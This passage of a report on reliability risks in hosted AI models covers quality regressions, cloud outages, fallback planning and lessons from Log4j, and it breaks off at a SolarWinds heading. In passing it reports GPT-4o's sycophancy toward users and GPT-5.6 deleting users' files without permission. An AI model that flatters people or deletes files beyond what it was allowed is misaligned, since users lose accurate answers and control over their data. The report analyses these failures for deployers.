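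Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency and pointed to the specific technical causes it had documented. Users also suspected that it was saving scarce computing power. The company acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure but has repeatedly said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Outsiders cannot verify that claim from the published account. The 4 March change knowingly gave up a little quality for speed, although Anthropic told users about it in the product at the time.

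The size of the decline is also uncertain. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. In the same article, the security company Veracode reports that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.1 and 50 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Veracode compared different models rather than the same product before and after a change, so its figures neither support nor contradict Kennedy's.

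A dispute may continue after a company says it has removed a faulty change. A Reddit user reported that the brevity instruction was still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it. InfoQ treats this as confirmed, but it rests on one user's account, and the improvement the user saw after adding a workaround could have had another cause. Another commenter pointed out that people working interactively can notice and correct poor answers, while an automated pipeline may pass an error through several more tasks before anyone sees it.

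### Unauthorised prompt changes in Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. On Wednesday 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. The behaviour lasted a few hours.

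The cause was a new instruction in the system prompt. The following night, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m., directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to Gizmodo. The company gave the time in Pacific Standard Time, but California was on daylight time, so an investigator comparing it with activity logs would have to allow for an hour's difference. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said that it had reversed the change, which had bypassed its review process for prompts, and that it would add further checks.

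The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed unauthorised prompt changes for two incidents, one in February and one in May. After the May incident, the company published Grok's system prompts on the software site GitHub, where outsiders can look for changes. Grok had also produced output that cast doubt on the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. When The Decoder reported on this, xAI had not clarified whether the May prompt change was responsible.

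People noticed the strange answers within hours, partly because they were public and plainly off topic. A prompt change that made Grok slightly less accurate about baseball would probably have lasted much longer. xAI's statement concerned only the prompt for its reply bot on X, so the incident is not evidence that companies using Grok in their own products had the same problem.

### Quality failures that reached API customers

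The clearest documented case of worse answers reaching independent deployers dates from August and September 2025. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's status page, describes two bugs. One degraded responses to a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. The bugs affected the API as well as Anthropic's own products. Anthropic said that detailed user reports had helped it isolate them.

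The second bug affected three separate models, so the fault probably lay in software they shared rather than in any model's weights. Pinning a model snapshot would not have protected a deployer from such a fault. Switching from Sonnet 4 to Haiku 3.5 as a fallback would not have helped either, because both were affected during the same ten days.

The public record for 2026 consists mainly of short status notices. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), a copy of an OpenAI notice on a site that tracks outages, reports that GPT-5.6 Terra intermittently gave incomplete, malformed or unexpected answers on 14 August. The problem affected the API as well as ChatGPT and lasted about ten and a half hours. Malformed answers can be easier to detect than fluent text with a wrong fact, because a deployer's software may catch them automatically, for example when a required field is missing.

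Notices about OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol are harder to interpret. OpenAI released it on 29 September, only a week after the version it replaced, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI reported degraded performance in Codex, its programming agent, and in ChatGPT's Work mode. Pingoru, another tracking site, also lists the Codex API as affected in its copy of the notice, *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026).

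On 27 October, OpenAI opened a second entry, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which listed the Chat Completions, Responses and Batch API services. In its opening message, OpenAI said it was investigating "a potential issue" but gave no cause, and deployers could not tell from the message whether answers were wrong, slow or missing. OpenAI used the same message that evening in *Degraded Performace on ChatGPT Work* (2026), so it appears to be standard text. Deployers also had at most four weeks of their own GPT-6.1 Sol results to compare with that day's.

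A status entry with "degraded" in its title does not always report worse answers. On 27 November, Anthropic published an entry titled *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), but its updates describe a rise in failed requests. Anyone who counts quality failures by the titles of status entries will therefore include some losses of service.

Some 2026 problems reached the public with less explanation still:

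- In May, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.5 was "performing worse for some users", as Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) records. It applied a fix about eight hours after the first notice, which did not name a cause or say whether the API was affected.
- In August, people on OpenAI's forum complained in the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that ChatGPT had answered with a smaller model while displaying the name of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reply said that the team was looking into it. One user had seen the problem only in ordinary chats, not in Codex or Work mode.

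A model can also have a serious flaw from the start. Jucan (2026), in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files without permission, and that the company called these rare, good-faith mistakes. If the flaw is in the original release, the provider has no earlier, sound version of that model to restore, so it has to train or instruct the model differently, restrict what it may do, or move users to another model.

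### How long the responses took

The dates below come from the companies' accounts, press reports and copies of status notices. "Mitigated" means the provider had applied its first effective fix, and "explained" means it had published a cause.

| Case | Fault introduced | First reports | Acknowledged | Mitigated | Explained | Reached API customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, 2025 | 24 April | By 27 April | Week of 28 April | 27 April; rollback from 28 April | 2 May | Not stated |
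| Grok prompt change, 2025 | 14 May | 14 May | 15 May | By 15 May | 15 May | Not stated |
| Claude, first bug, 2025 | 5 August | Unknown | Early September | 4 September | 17 September | Yes |
| Claude, second bug, 2025 | 26 August | Unknown | Early September | 5 September | 17 September | Yes |
| Claude Code, lower effort, 2026 | 4 March | Early March | By 23 April | 7 April | 23 April | No |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning, 2026 | 26 March | Unknown | By 23 April | 10 April | 23 April | No |
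| Claude Code, brevity instruction, 2026 | 16 April | Unknown | By 23 April | 20 April | 23 April | No |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Unknown | By 15 May | 15 May | 16 May | Unknown | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 14 August | After about 10.5 hours | Unknown | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex and Work, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 13 October | Unknown | Unknown | Codex API |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 27 October | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

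In the incidents with a known start, the first fix took from less than two days for Grok to 34 days for Claude Code's effort setting. The two bugs in Claude's API lasted 30 and 10 days. OpenAI took three days to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy and spent most of that time recognising the problem. Once it decided to act, it changed the prompt the same night and restored the old model in about a day. The reasoning bug in Claude Code took 15 days to fix, including more than a week to find the cause. In these two cases, earlier recognition would have helped more than faster rollback.

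The table is a poor basis for ranking the companies, because the cases differ more in how hard the fault was to trace than in which company responded. Obvious misbehaviour from one change is much easier to trace than a small drop in quality that affects some users. The companies also seldom give the date of the first complaint, so outsiders cannot tell whether a provider received reports late or was slow to believe them.

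Aggregators can introduce further errors. Pingoru's summary of the GPT-5.5 incident lists the same minute for the start and the end, but the updates below it cover about 32 hours. A researcher who collected only the summary fields would record a duration of zero.

### Evidence about other companies' products

Published accounts probably overrepresent faults that had already embarrassed the companies. OpenAI explained GPT-4o's behaviour after users had widely shared examples, and Anthropic explained Claude Code's after weeks of complaints. Faults that attract less attention may get only a one-line notice, or none. The companies have begun to report some problems more systematically, but they still choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is voluntary. It was released in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from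 the previous six months.

Several of the best-documented cases occurred in the providers' own products. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o covers ChatGPT, where the company could see how people reacted and change the system prompt for everyone. Deployers who use a model through an API write their own prompts, and the provider may never see their users' complaints. A fault like GPT-4o's could therefore take longer to recognise in API products and be harder to reduce by quickly changing the instructions.

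Claude Code's faults affected companies that had built agents with the Agent SDK, but not deployers that sent requests straight to the API. Anthropic did not say how many SDK customers were affected or what happened in their products. A deployer can at least tell its own users the source of a problem. On 31 August 2026, GitHub attributed a loss of service to its "upstream model provider" in *Elevated rate of errors for OpenAI models provided by Copilot* (2026).

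The 2025 bugs in Claude's API are the best evidence of a quality failure that spread from one company to others. The status entry lists the affected models and dates, but it doesn't count the affected deployers or describe any harm to their users. A company that had used Sonnet 4 to summarise medical notes could search its records for summaries written between 5 August and 5 September, but because the bugs affected only some requests, it would have had to recheck every summary to find the faulty ones.

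## Outages at cloud and model providers

Outages are better documented publicly than drops in quality, because the company responsible often publishes start and end times. OpenAI, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Cloudflare have each published a detailed postmortem of an outage, explaining what failed and how staff repaired it. All four outages began in the infrastructure that connects programs to one another, not in a language model, but hosted models also depend on that infrastructure.

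### A monitoring tool that locked out OpenAI's engineers

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, groups of machines managed by software called Kubernetes. In each cluster, a control plane handles administration and a data plane handles customers' requests. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that the data plane can run largely without the control plane. But OpenAI's programs found one another through DNS, which translates names into network addresses, and DNS depended on the control plane.

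On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new service to collect measurements from its control planes. The configuration made every machine send demanding requests to the control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster, so doubling the number of machines roughly quadrupled the load. OpenAI had tried the service in a test cluster the day before and seen no problem, because the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size. It had checked processor and memory use, but not the load on the control plane.

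Each machine kept a temporary copy of the addresses it needed, so services kept working while the control planes failed. The copies expired over the next 20 minutes, and by then the change had reached nearly every cluster. Alerts fired at 3:13 p.m. Pacific Time, three minutes before customers were affected, and engineers identified the cause at 3:16. But they needed the control plane to remove the new service, and it was too overloaded to respond. They shrank clusters, blocked administrative requests and added servers until they regained enough control. The last cluster recovered at 7:38 p.m., so OpenAI knew the cause for almost the whole outage. It has since promised to build emergency access that works even when a control plane is overloaded.

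### Faulty data that spread worldwide

Google Cloud releases new code one region at a time to limit the harm from a bad release. On 29 May 2025, it used this process to add a feature to Service Control, the system that checks whether requests to Google's services are within a customer's quota. The feature contained a bug, but no existing policy made the faulty lines run, so the release looked sound in every region.

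On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database of Google's Service Control. The database copied it around the world within seconds, according to Google's report as quoted by Willison (2025). Service Control then tried to use data that did not exist, crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region. According to a copy of the report posted by Ventrata, a software company, Google had built a switch to turn the new check off, but no feature flag to turn it on gradually. Engineers bypassed the check and restored most regions within two hours. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* notes that servers customers were already running were not directly affected.

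Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. It uses a model to score how likely each visit is to come from a bot, and the model reads its list of features from a file. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines, because attackers change their methods quickly. That morning, staff changed some database permissions, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicate rows. The file grew past a fixed limit of 200 features, and the software that routes traffic crashed when it read the file.

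According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage was hard to diagnose because the network repeatedly recovered and failed, which looked like an attack. This happened because staff were updating the database in stages, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. Cloudflare's status page runs on outside infrastructure but happened to go down at the same time, which strengthened the suspicion of an attack. An automated test had detected trouble within three minutes, but staff took about two hours to become confident that the file was the trigger.

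Google had released its code gradually, and Cloudflare was changing its database gradually, but both sent the resulting data everywhere almost at once. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update spread similarly. A model provider's system prompts, classifier settings and routing tables are also data of this kind, so releasing new weights in stages does not slow the spread of a bad setting.

### Recoveries that overloaded themselves

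The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 needed no new release at all. It began with a timing bug in the software that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. A program called the Planner regularly writes new lists of addresses, and several copies of a second program, the Enactor, put them into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence:

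1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor finally applied its outdated list over the new one, because it didn't repeat the check.
4. The second Enactor deleted that list as out of date, which left DynamoDB's main regional address empty.

The software could not repair the result by itself. (In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a record of a later talk, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard attributes the bug to three Enactors, not two.) From 11:48 p.m. Pacific Time, programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored DynamoDB's addresses by 2:25 a.m., after repairing internal tools that the outage had also broken.

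A second problem appeared when the database came back. AWS keeps a lease, a regularly renewed registration, for each physical server on which it can start customers' virtual servers. Many leases had lapsed during the outage, and the software now tried to renew them all. There were so many that renewals timed out before finishing and had to be queued again. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for ending it. At 4:14 a.m., engineers slowed incoming work and began restarting the software, and by 5:28 all the leases were back.

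A backlog of network settings then left new servers without working connections. Automatic health checks alternately failed and passed these servers, and sometimes removed healthy capacity. AWS turned off part of that automation at 9:36 a.m. and reported that the event ended at 2:20 p.m. The effects continued for almost twelve hours after the original fault, which had lasted about two and a half hours.

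Recovering systems were overloaded in the other three outages too. In Google's us-central1 region, restarting tasks overwhelmed the policy database because they retried without random, increasing delays, according to BestHub's summary of Google's report. At Cloudflare, a backlog of logins and retries slowed the customer dashboard for about 50 minutes after the main repair. At OpenAI, many services simultaneously tried to download what they needed.

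Deployers can add to a provider's overload by retrying failed requests. If an insurer's app, its gateway and its host each try a failing request up to three times, one customer's question can become 27 calls to the provider (3 × 3 × 3). Random, increasing delays between attempts spread these calls out, and a limit on total attempts reduces their number.

### Detection, duration and status pages

Restoring the main service took between about two and three hours in each case, but full recovery times varied far more:

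| Outage | Began | Main service largely back after | Full recovery after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3:16 p.m. Pacific | 2 h 20 min (API) | 4 h 22 min |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | About 10:50 a.m. Pacific | 2 h in most regions | Up to 7 h 27 min |
| AWS, 2025 | 11:48 p.m. Pacific | 2 h 52 min (DynamoDB) | 14 h 32 min |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | 11:28 a.m. UTC | 3 h 2 min | 5 h 38 min |

The last column depends on what each company counts. Google's preliminary report gave a duration of three hours, with later recovery for some products, according to TheNote's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues*. The longer figure in the table is how long Google's status entry ran. AWS did not finish restoring some data-warehouse clusters until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the official end of its outage.

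Customers can learn of a failure later than these start times suggest. According to the copy in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), Google posted its first public update 55 minutes after the recorded start. At AWS, customers could not open or read support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as designed, but AWS had planned only for the system that supplied account details to fail, and it instead returned invalid responses that locked out legitimate customers.

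A provider's published uptime may also differ from what a deployer experiences. OpenAI's entry *Elevated Errors On API* (2026), opened on 9 November 2026, listed 14 affected parts of its API, including login and both of its main text services. According to the same page, availability figures are averages across models, customer tiers and error types. To measure its own downtime, a deployer has to count its own failed requests.

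### Claude, Grok and ChatGPT on 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, three of the best-known AI services had trouble at once. Such outages are common one at a time, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called the combination unusual. The times below are Pacific and come from status entries and company statements in press reports:

| Service | Began | Ended | Company's explanation |
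|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:07 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | Fix at 8:17, resolved at 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

By these entries, all three had problems from 7:43 to 9:16, or 93 minutes. If only the routing error counts as OpenAI's outage, the overlap was 34 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports a later period of errors at OpenAI, which helps explain the gap between the fix and the final all-clear. Reports disagree on some details, including when OpenAI's incident ended. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives 9:15, while Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* gives 9:55.

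Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a Slovenian report, puts them between 7:45 and 8:15. Google had not acknowledged an incident when CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* was published, so the evidence for a fourth outage is weaker.

The outage affected people who had no direct contract with the providers. Duke University's IT office (OIT) posted its own notice, *AI* (2026), for staff and students. At 11:33 a.m. Pacific, 98 minutes after OpenAI's all-clear, it confirmed that OpenAI's services were working again.

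#### A shared dependency

Claude and Grok are linked by a documented computing deal. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX securities filing on Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity across two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. After the Memphis outage, SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them. The Claude and Grok failures began within minutes of each other.

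That still does not establish that Memphis caused Claude's errors. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 after struggling to make it work for Grok, so Claude and Grok may mostly use different buildings. Anthropic also rents capacity from other companies. The recorded start of Claude's errors was seven minutes before Grok's, but status entries are too imprecise to settle the order. Anthropic named no supplier in September 2026, although in October 2025 it had attributed a two-and-a-half-hour disruption to an "upstream provider error" that exposed a problem in its own systems (*Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*).

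No published source connects OpenAI to Memphis. ITPro found no reports of downtime at AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally. A smaller shared supplier without a public status page could still have failed.

#### Users moving between services

People who lost Claude or Grok may have opened ChatGPT instead, and the extra traffic may have exposed a weakness in OpenAI's routing. The timing fits, since OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour after the other two outages. But OpenAI did not mention a surge, and a routing error can happen at any load. OpenAI's traffic records would show whether demand rose before 7:43 that morning, but outsiders cannot see them.

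#### Coincidence

The chance that three services have trouble at the same time by coincidence depends heavily on how often each one has trouble. If each is in trouble for a fraction f of the time, in incidents that last d hours, and the failures are independent, all three overlap at a rate of 3f³ ÷ d per hour. With three-hour incidents, that is about once in 114 years if each service is in trouble 1 percent of the time, and about once in four years at 3 percent. The real rate may be higher, because heavy use and new releases are both likely on weekday mornings.

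A mixed explanation requires less coincidence. If Memphis did take down both Claude and Grok, only OpenAI's failure has to be a coincidence. If OpenAI has trouble 1 percent of the time, an independent incident there has about a 2 percent chance of overlapping a given three-hour window. A shared cause for two services is compatible with a separate cause for the third, though this does not establish that the mixed explanation is true.

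Outages that happen at the same time may have different causes. In an earlier case, in March 2026, some people blamed a Claude outage on a simultaneous incident at AWS data centres in the Middle East. The blogger Vonng argues that a sudden rise in users had overloaded Claude's login and web systems, and that the gradual recovery fitted overload better than destroyed hardware.

None of the three companies appears to have published a full postmortem of the 3 September outage. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that SpaceXAI did not disclose what went wrong in Memphis. AWS, by comparison, promises to publish a summary after any event with broad and significant customer impact, and to keep it online for at least five years. Without similar summaries from model providers, a deployer cannot tell whether its main model and its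 fallback share a supplier.

### How much a fallback provider helps

A small amount of shared downtime can remove most of the benefit a deployer expects from a second provider. Suppose two providers are each down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time 0.01 percent of the time, or 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from causes that affect both at once. Reliability engineers call this fraction β (beta). If p is each provider's downtime, then approximately:

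time both are down = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is 0.1 percent, and the second is 0.9 percent times 0.9 percent, or about 0.008 percent. The total is about 0.11 percent, or nine and a half hours a year, which is eleven times the figure for independent outages. A fallback still prevents almost nine tenths of the downtime. In the formula Gorbett and colleagues give for two models' errors, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1.

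Changing one assumption at a time shows where effort pays off:

| Assumption | Both down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outages | 0.010% | 0.9 |
| A tenth of downtime is shared | 0.108% | 9.5 |
| As above, but the fallback's separate downtime is halved | 0.104% | 9.1 |
| As above, but the shared downtime is halved instead | 0.058% | 5.1 |
| A tenth is shared, and one in 20 of the main provider's separate outages also overloads the fallback | 0.153% | 13.4 |

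A more reliable fallback barely changes the result, while removing a shared supplier nearly halves the time when no model is available. The last row represents the possibility that users moved to ChatGPT on 3 September. However, β is hard to estimate. If incidents last three hours, these assumptions give only about three shared outages a year, so even a careful deployer would need several years of records, and suppliers may change in that time.

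The calculation also covers only whether a model responds. Different models can make similar errors, so a fallback that responds may still get the same cases wrong as the primary model.

On 3 September, a company that used OpenAI's API as a fallback for Claude may have kept its products running. Xinhua lists the APIs of Claude and Grok among the affected services, but for OpenAI it mentions only ChatGPT and Codex. Duke's notice, however, said the problem also affected other applications that rely on OpenAI's models.

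### Why outages are a poor guide to degraded models

OpenAI's alerts fired before customers were affected, and Cloudflare's test detected its failure in three minutes. Such alarms don't fire when a degraded model returns plausible answers. Anthropic's bugs of August and September 2025 lasted for weeks. Its first status entry described two bugs, and its later postmortem, quoted by Willison, listed three.

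In Cloudflare's outage, one faulty file caused an obvious failure for some customers and wrong results with no error message for others. The file arrived while Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its routing software. The new version crashed and returned errors. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away large numbers of real people.

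Deployers often assume, as AWS did about its support site, that a broken component will fail to answer. Suppose the insurer in the invented case switches to another model after five failed requests in a row. That rule would have worked on 3 September, but it would never be triggered by a missing "not", because every request succeeds.

An outage is also easier to clean up after than degraded answers. The insurer's logs list the requests that failed, so staff can run them again, but they would have to find the degraded answers before rerunning those requests.

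A deployer could automatically test answer quality and switch models when the score falls. Such a test would be noisier than a count of failed requests. Acting on an unreliable signal can be dangerous, as when AWS's health checks removed working machines. AWS is now limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. An insurer that switches models automatically could use a similar limit, for example by moving a tenth of its traffic first and comparing the two models' answers before moving the rest.

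## Lessons from Log4j, SolarWinds and CrowdStrike

A provider can usually repair a hosted model once for everyone who uses it. With ordinary software, each customer often runs its own copy and has to repair it separately, as happened after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the Log4j flaw of 2021 and the CrowdStrike crash of 2024. A government review and the companies' own reports record who noticed each problem, who warned whom, and how much work remained once a fix existed.

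### Log4j and its repeated patches

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record their activity, such as failed logins. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. In 2013 they accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j fetch data from other computers while it wrote a record. An attacker who got specially written text into a record, perhaps by typing it into a login form, could make the program download and run the attacker's code.

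Nobody reported the flaw to ASF for eight years. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first investigation by a US government panel on major cyber incidents, gives this sequence:

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | A security engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reports the flaw to ASF, with a working example |
| 29 November | ASF starts reviewing a fix in public view |
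| 5–6 December | ASF adds the fix to its public code and labels a candidate release, but issues no security warning |
| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts a partly redacted picture of an exploit on WeChat |
| 10 December | ASF releases version 2.15.0 and publishes the flaw's identifier |
| 14 December | A second flaw becomes public, which version 2.16.0 fixes |
| 18 December | A third flaw becomes public, which version 2.17.0 fixes |
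| 28 December | A fourth flaw becomes public, which version 2.17.1 fixes |

An organisation that followed every Log4j release therefore upgraded four times in less than three weeks. Attackers moved faster. One technology company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable systems within two hours of the vulnerability's publication, and five days later Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second. Security researchers were scanning too, and many organisations could not tell the researchers' harmless scans from attacks.

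### Why organisations could not find their own copies

The Apache Software Foundation gives Log4j away, so it has no list of users to warn. People downloaded it 28.6 million times in the three months before the flaw became public, and almost 7,000 other open-source projects depended on it.

Many organisations had Log4j without choosing it. Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling system that includes another company's reporting tool, which contains Log4j. The hospital's list of installed programs shows only the scheduling system. Even the maker of that system may have to ask the maker of the reporting tool, and the hospital has to wait for both. Some organisations used stopgaps, such as deleting the file that held the faulty feature, blocking suspicious traffic or disconnecting machines.

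CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, started a public list of products affected by the Log4j flaw on 13 December, and researchers and vendors added to it. Four days later, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours dealing with it on its own networks, about 16 years of work for one person.

The Board found that the organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j and had staff and procedures ready. It also found that the engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw responsibly, ASF took it seriously, and governments quickly issued guidance. But there was so much guidance, from so many sources, that defenders struggled to decide which to follow.

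Attackers used the Log4j flaw less than many experts had predicted, and the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. But the evidence for this is limited, because many organisations did not record attacks that used the flaw and nobody collected reports centrally.

The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" because it expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for years, perhaps a decade or longer, although a fix had existed since December 2021. Some owners do not know they have a copy, and others may reinstall an old version by mistake.

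### What differs when the component is a model

A flaw in a hosted model need not become endemic, because the provider can change the model for everyone or retire the faulty snapshot, although it cannot recall copies of open-weight models. The provider also has account records showing who sent requests to which snapshot. The Apache Software Foundation never had such records for Log4j. However, the provider's records may identify only the host or gateway that forwarded a request.

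A flaw can be harder to repair in a model than in ordinary software. The Apache Software Foundation could change the faulty code in Log4j, and users could check whether their copies still contained it. A model has no single line to delete, and more training may only make a fault rarer. Suppose a model omits the word "not" from one summary in 500, and its provider claims that retraining has reduced the rate to fewer than one in 5,000. A tester would need about 15,000 summaries without a single such error to confirm this with 95 percent confidence.

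Affected versions are also harder to define for an AI model than for a software library. The Log4j flaw first appeared in version 2.0-beta9 and the first fix came in 2.15.0, so users could tell from their version number whether to act. The bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 affected only some requests, to several models, on different dates. A warning about such a fault has to specify the model, dates, host and kind of request, and deployers can tell whether it applies to them only if they have recorded all four.

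### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program. With an SBOM for every product it had bought, the hospital could in principle have searched for Log4j and found the scheduling system in minutes. The Board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported finding Log4j that way. The lists described components inconsistently, often lacked version numbers, and were hard to search automatically.

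Governments have since tried to standardise software bills of materials. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from several countries issued jointly in July, applies to all software. A hosted AI model is both an AI system and cloud software, and Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), notes that SBOMs for both may need additional elements.

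In May 2026, the G7 cybersecurity agencies published a separate set of minimum elements for AI software bills of materials. It calls for a record of models, datasets, software components, providers, licences and dependencies, according to CyberMaterial's *CISA Releases AI SBOM Guidance*. The guidance is voluntary, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects it to change as AI develops, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

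Tracing an upstream failure would require more detail than a model's name. A useful entry might look like this:

| Detail | For ordinary software | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Log4j 2.15.0 | The snapshot, or the alias and the snapshot behind it on each date |
| Supplier | The maker of the component | The provider, plus any host, gateway or reseller |
| Proof of identity | A code calculated from the files | The same for open weights, but seldom available for a hosted model |
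| Contents | Other components inside it | The base model and any later fine-tuning |
| Settings | Often outside the list | System prompts, safety classifiers and number format |
| Period of use | From installation to removal | The dates on which the product sent requests |

With such a record, the insurer in the invented case could check within minutes whether it had used the faulty snapshot after that Monday, but it would still have to find out which summaries were wrong.

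Much of the right-hand column depends on the provider. A deployer cannot record a safety classifier's version if the provider never discloses it, and an entry for an alias may be out of date the next day. A copy of Log4j on a hospital's computer stays the same until somebody replaces it, so a list made in March is still useful in December. For a hosted model, the list has to be a dated log, which the provider would need to supply or at least help fill in.

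### Whom to warn before a fix exists

An embargo keeps the details of a flaw private until a fix is ready. The software's maker may tell selected companies early so that they can prepare their own upgrades. Supporters argue that a public warning also reaches attackers, who can often act before customers can patch. Critics argue that secrets leak, and that everyone outside the chosen group stays exposed without knowing it, when they might have used a stopgap if told.

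The Apache Software Foundation considered an embargo impractical for Log4j because so many people used the software. It had no list of users, so it would also have had trouble deciding whom to tell early. Telling more companies would have helped more people but made a leak more likely. If each company has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the secret, a group of 20 keeps it 82 percent of the time and a group of 200 only 13 percent.

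For 11 days, ASF worked on the fix where anyone could read it, without warning the public about the danger. An attacker who followed the project's code could have worked out the flaw before ordinary users had any reason to look for it. The Board thought it reasonable to suspect that the company behind the WeChat post had learned of the flaw from the candidate release, but could not verify this. It recommends that projects treat a public code change that fixes a vulnerability as public disclosure, and issue the warning at the same time.

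The Log4j case gives some support for keeping a flaw secret briefly. The Board found no evidence that attackers used the flaw before 9 December, 15 days after the private report, though one company saw activity from 1 December that looked like tests of the Alibaba engineer's own example. A public warning on 24 November would probably have started the attacks before any upgrade existed, and the available stopgaps helped only people who knew where their copies of Log4j were.

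The case for a longer embargo among selected companies is much weaker. Large vendors could have used the time to prepare, but most of the organisations that needed to act were not on any list of companies to notify. Writing the fix in private and then warning everyone at the same time would have suited this flaw better.

Governments may also learn of a flaw during an embargo. Chinese rules require companies to tell the industry ministry about vulnerabilities in their own products within two days. The Board feared this would let the Chinese government exploit flaws before others could patch them. Alibaba told the ministry about Log4j on 13 December, 19 days after telling ASF. News reports said the ministry then suspended a partnership with the company. The Board could not confirm the reason for the suspension, but worried such a penalty would discourage researchers from reporting flaws to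 the people who can fix them.

Attackers may have less time to exploit a flaw in a hosted model, because deployers have nothing to install. If a provider learns that a certain phrasing gets past its safety classifier, it can change the classifier first and explain the change later. If the phrasing also works on competitors' models, the provider can warn a few other providers under embargo, which is far easier than warning 7,000 software projects.

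Secrecy makes sense only for flaws that someone could exploit. No attacker gains anything from learning that a model drops the word "not", and a clinic using the model needs to know at once so that it can check its patients' files. A provider with good evidence of such a fault has little reason to wait for a fix before telling every deployer that might be affected.

### SolarWinds: a valid signature on malicious code

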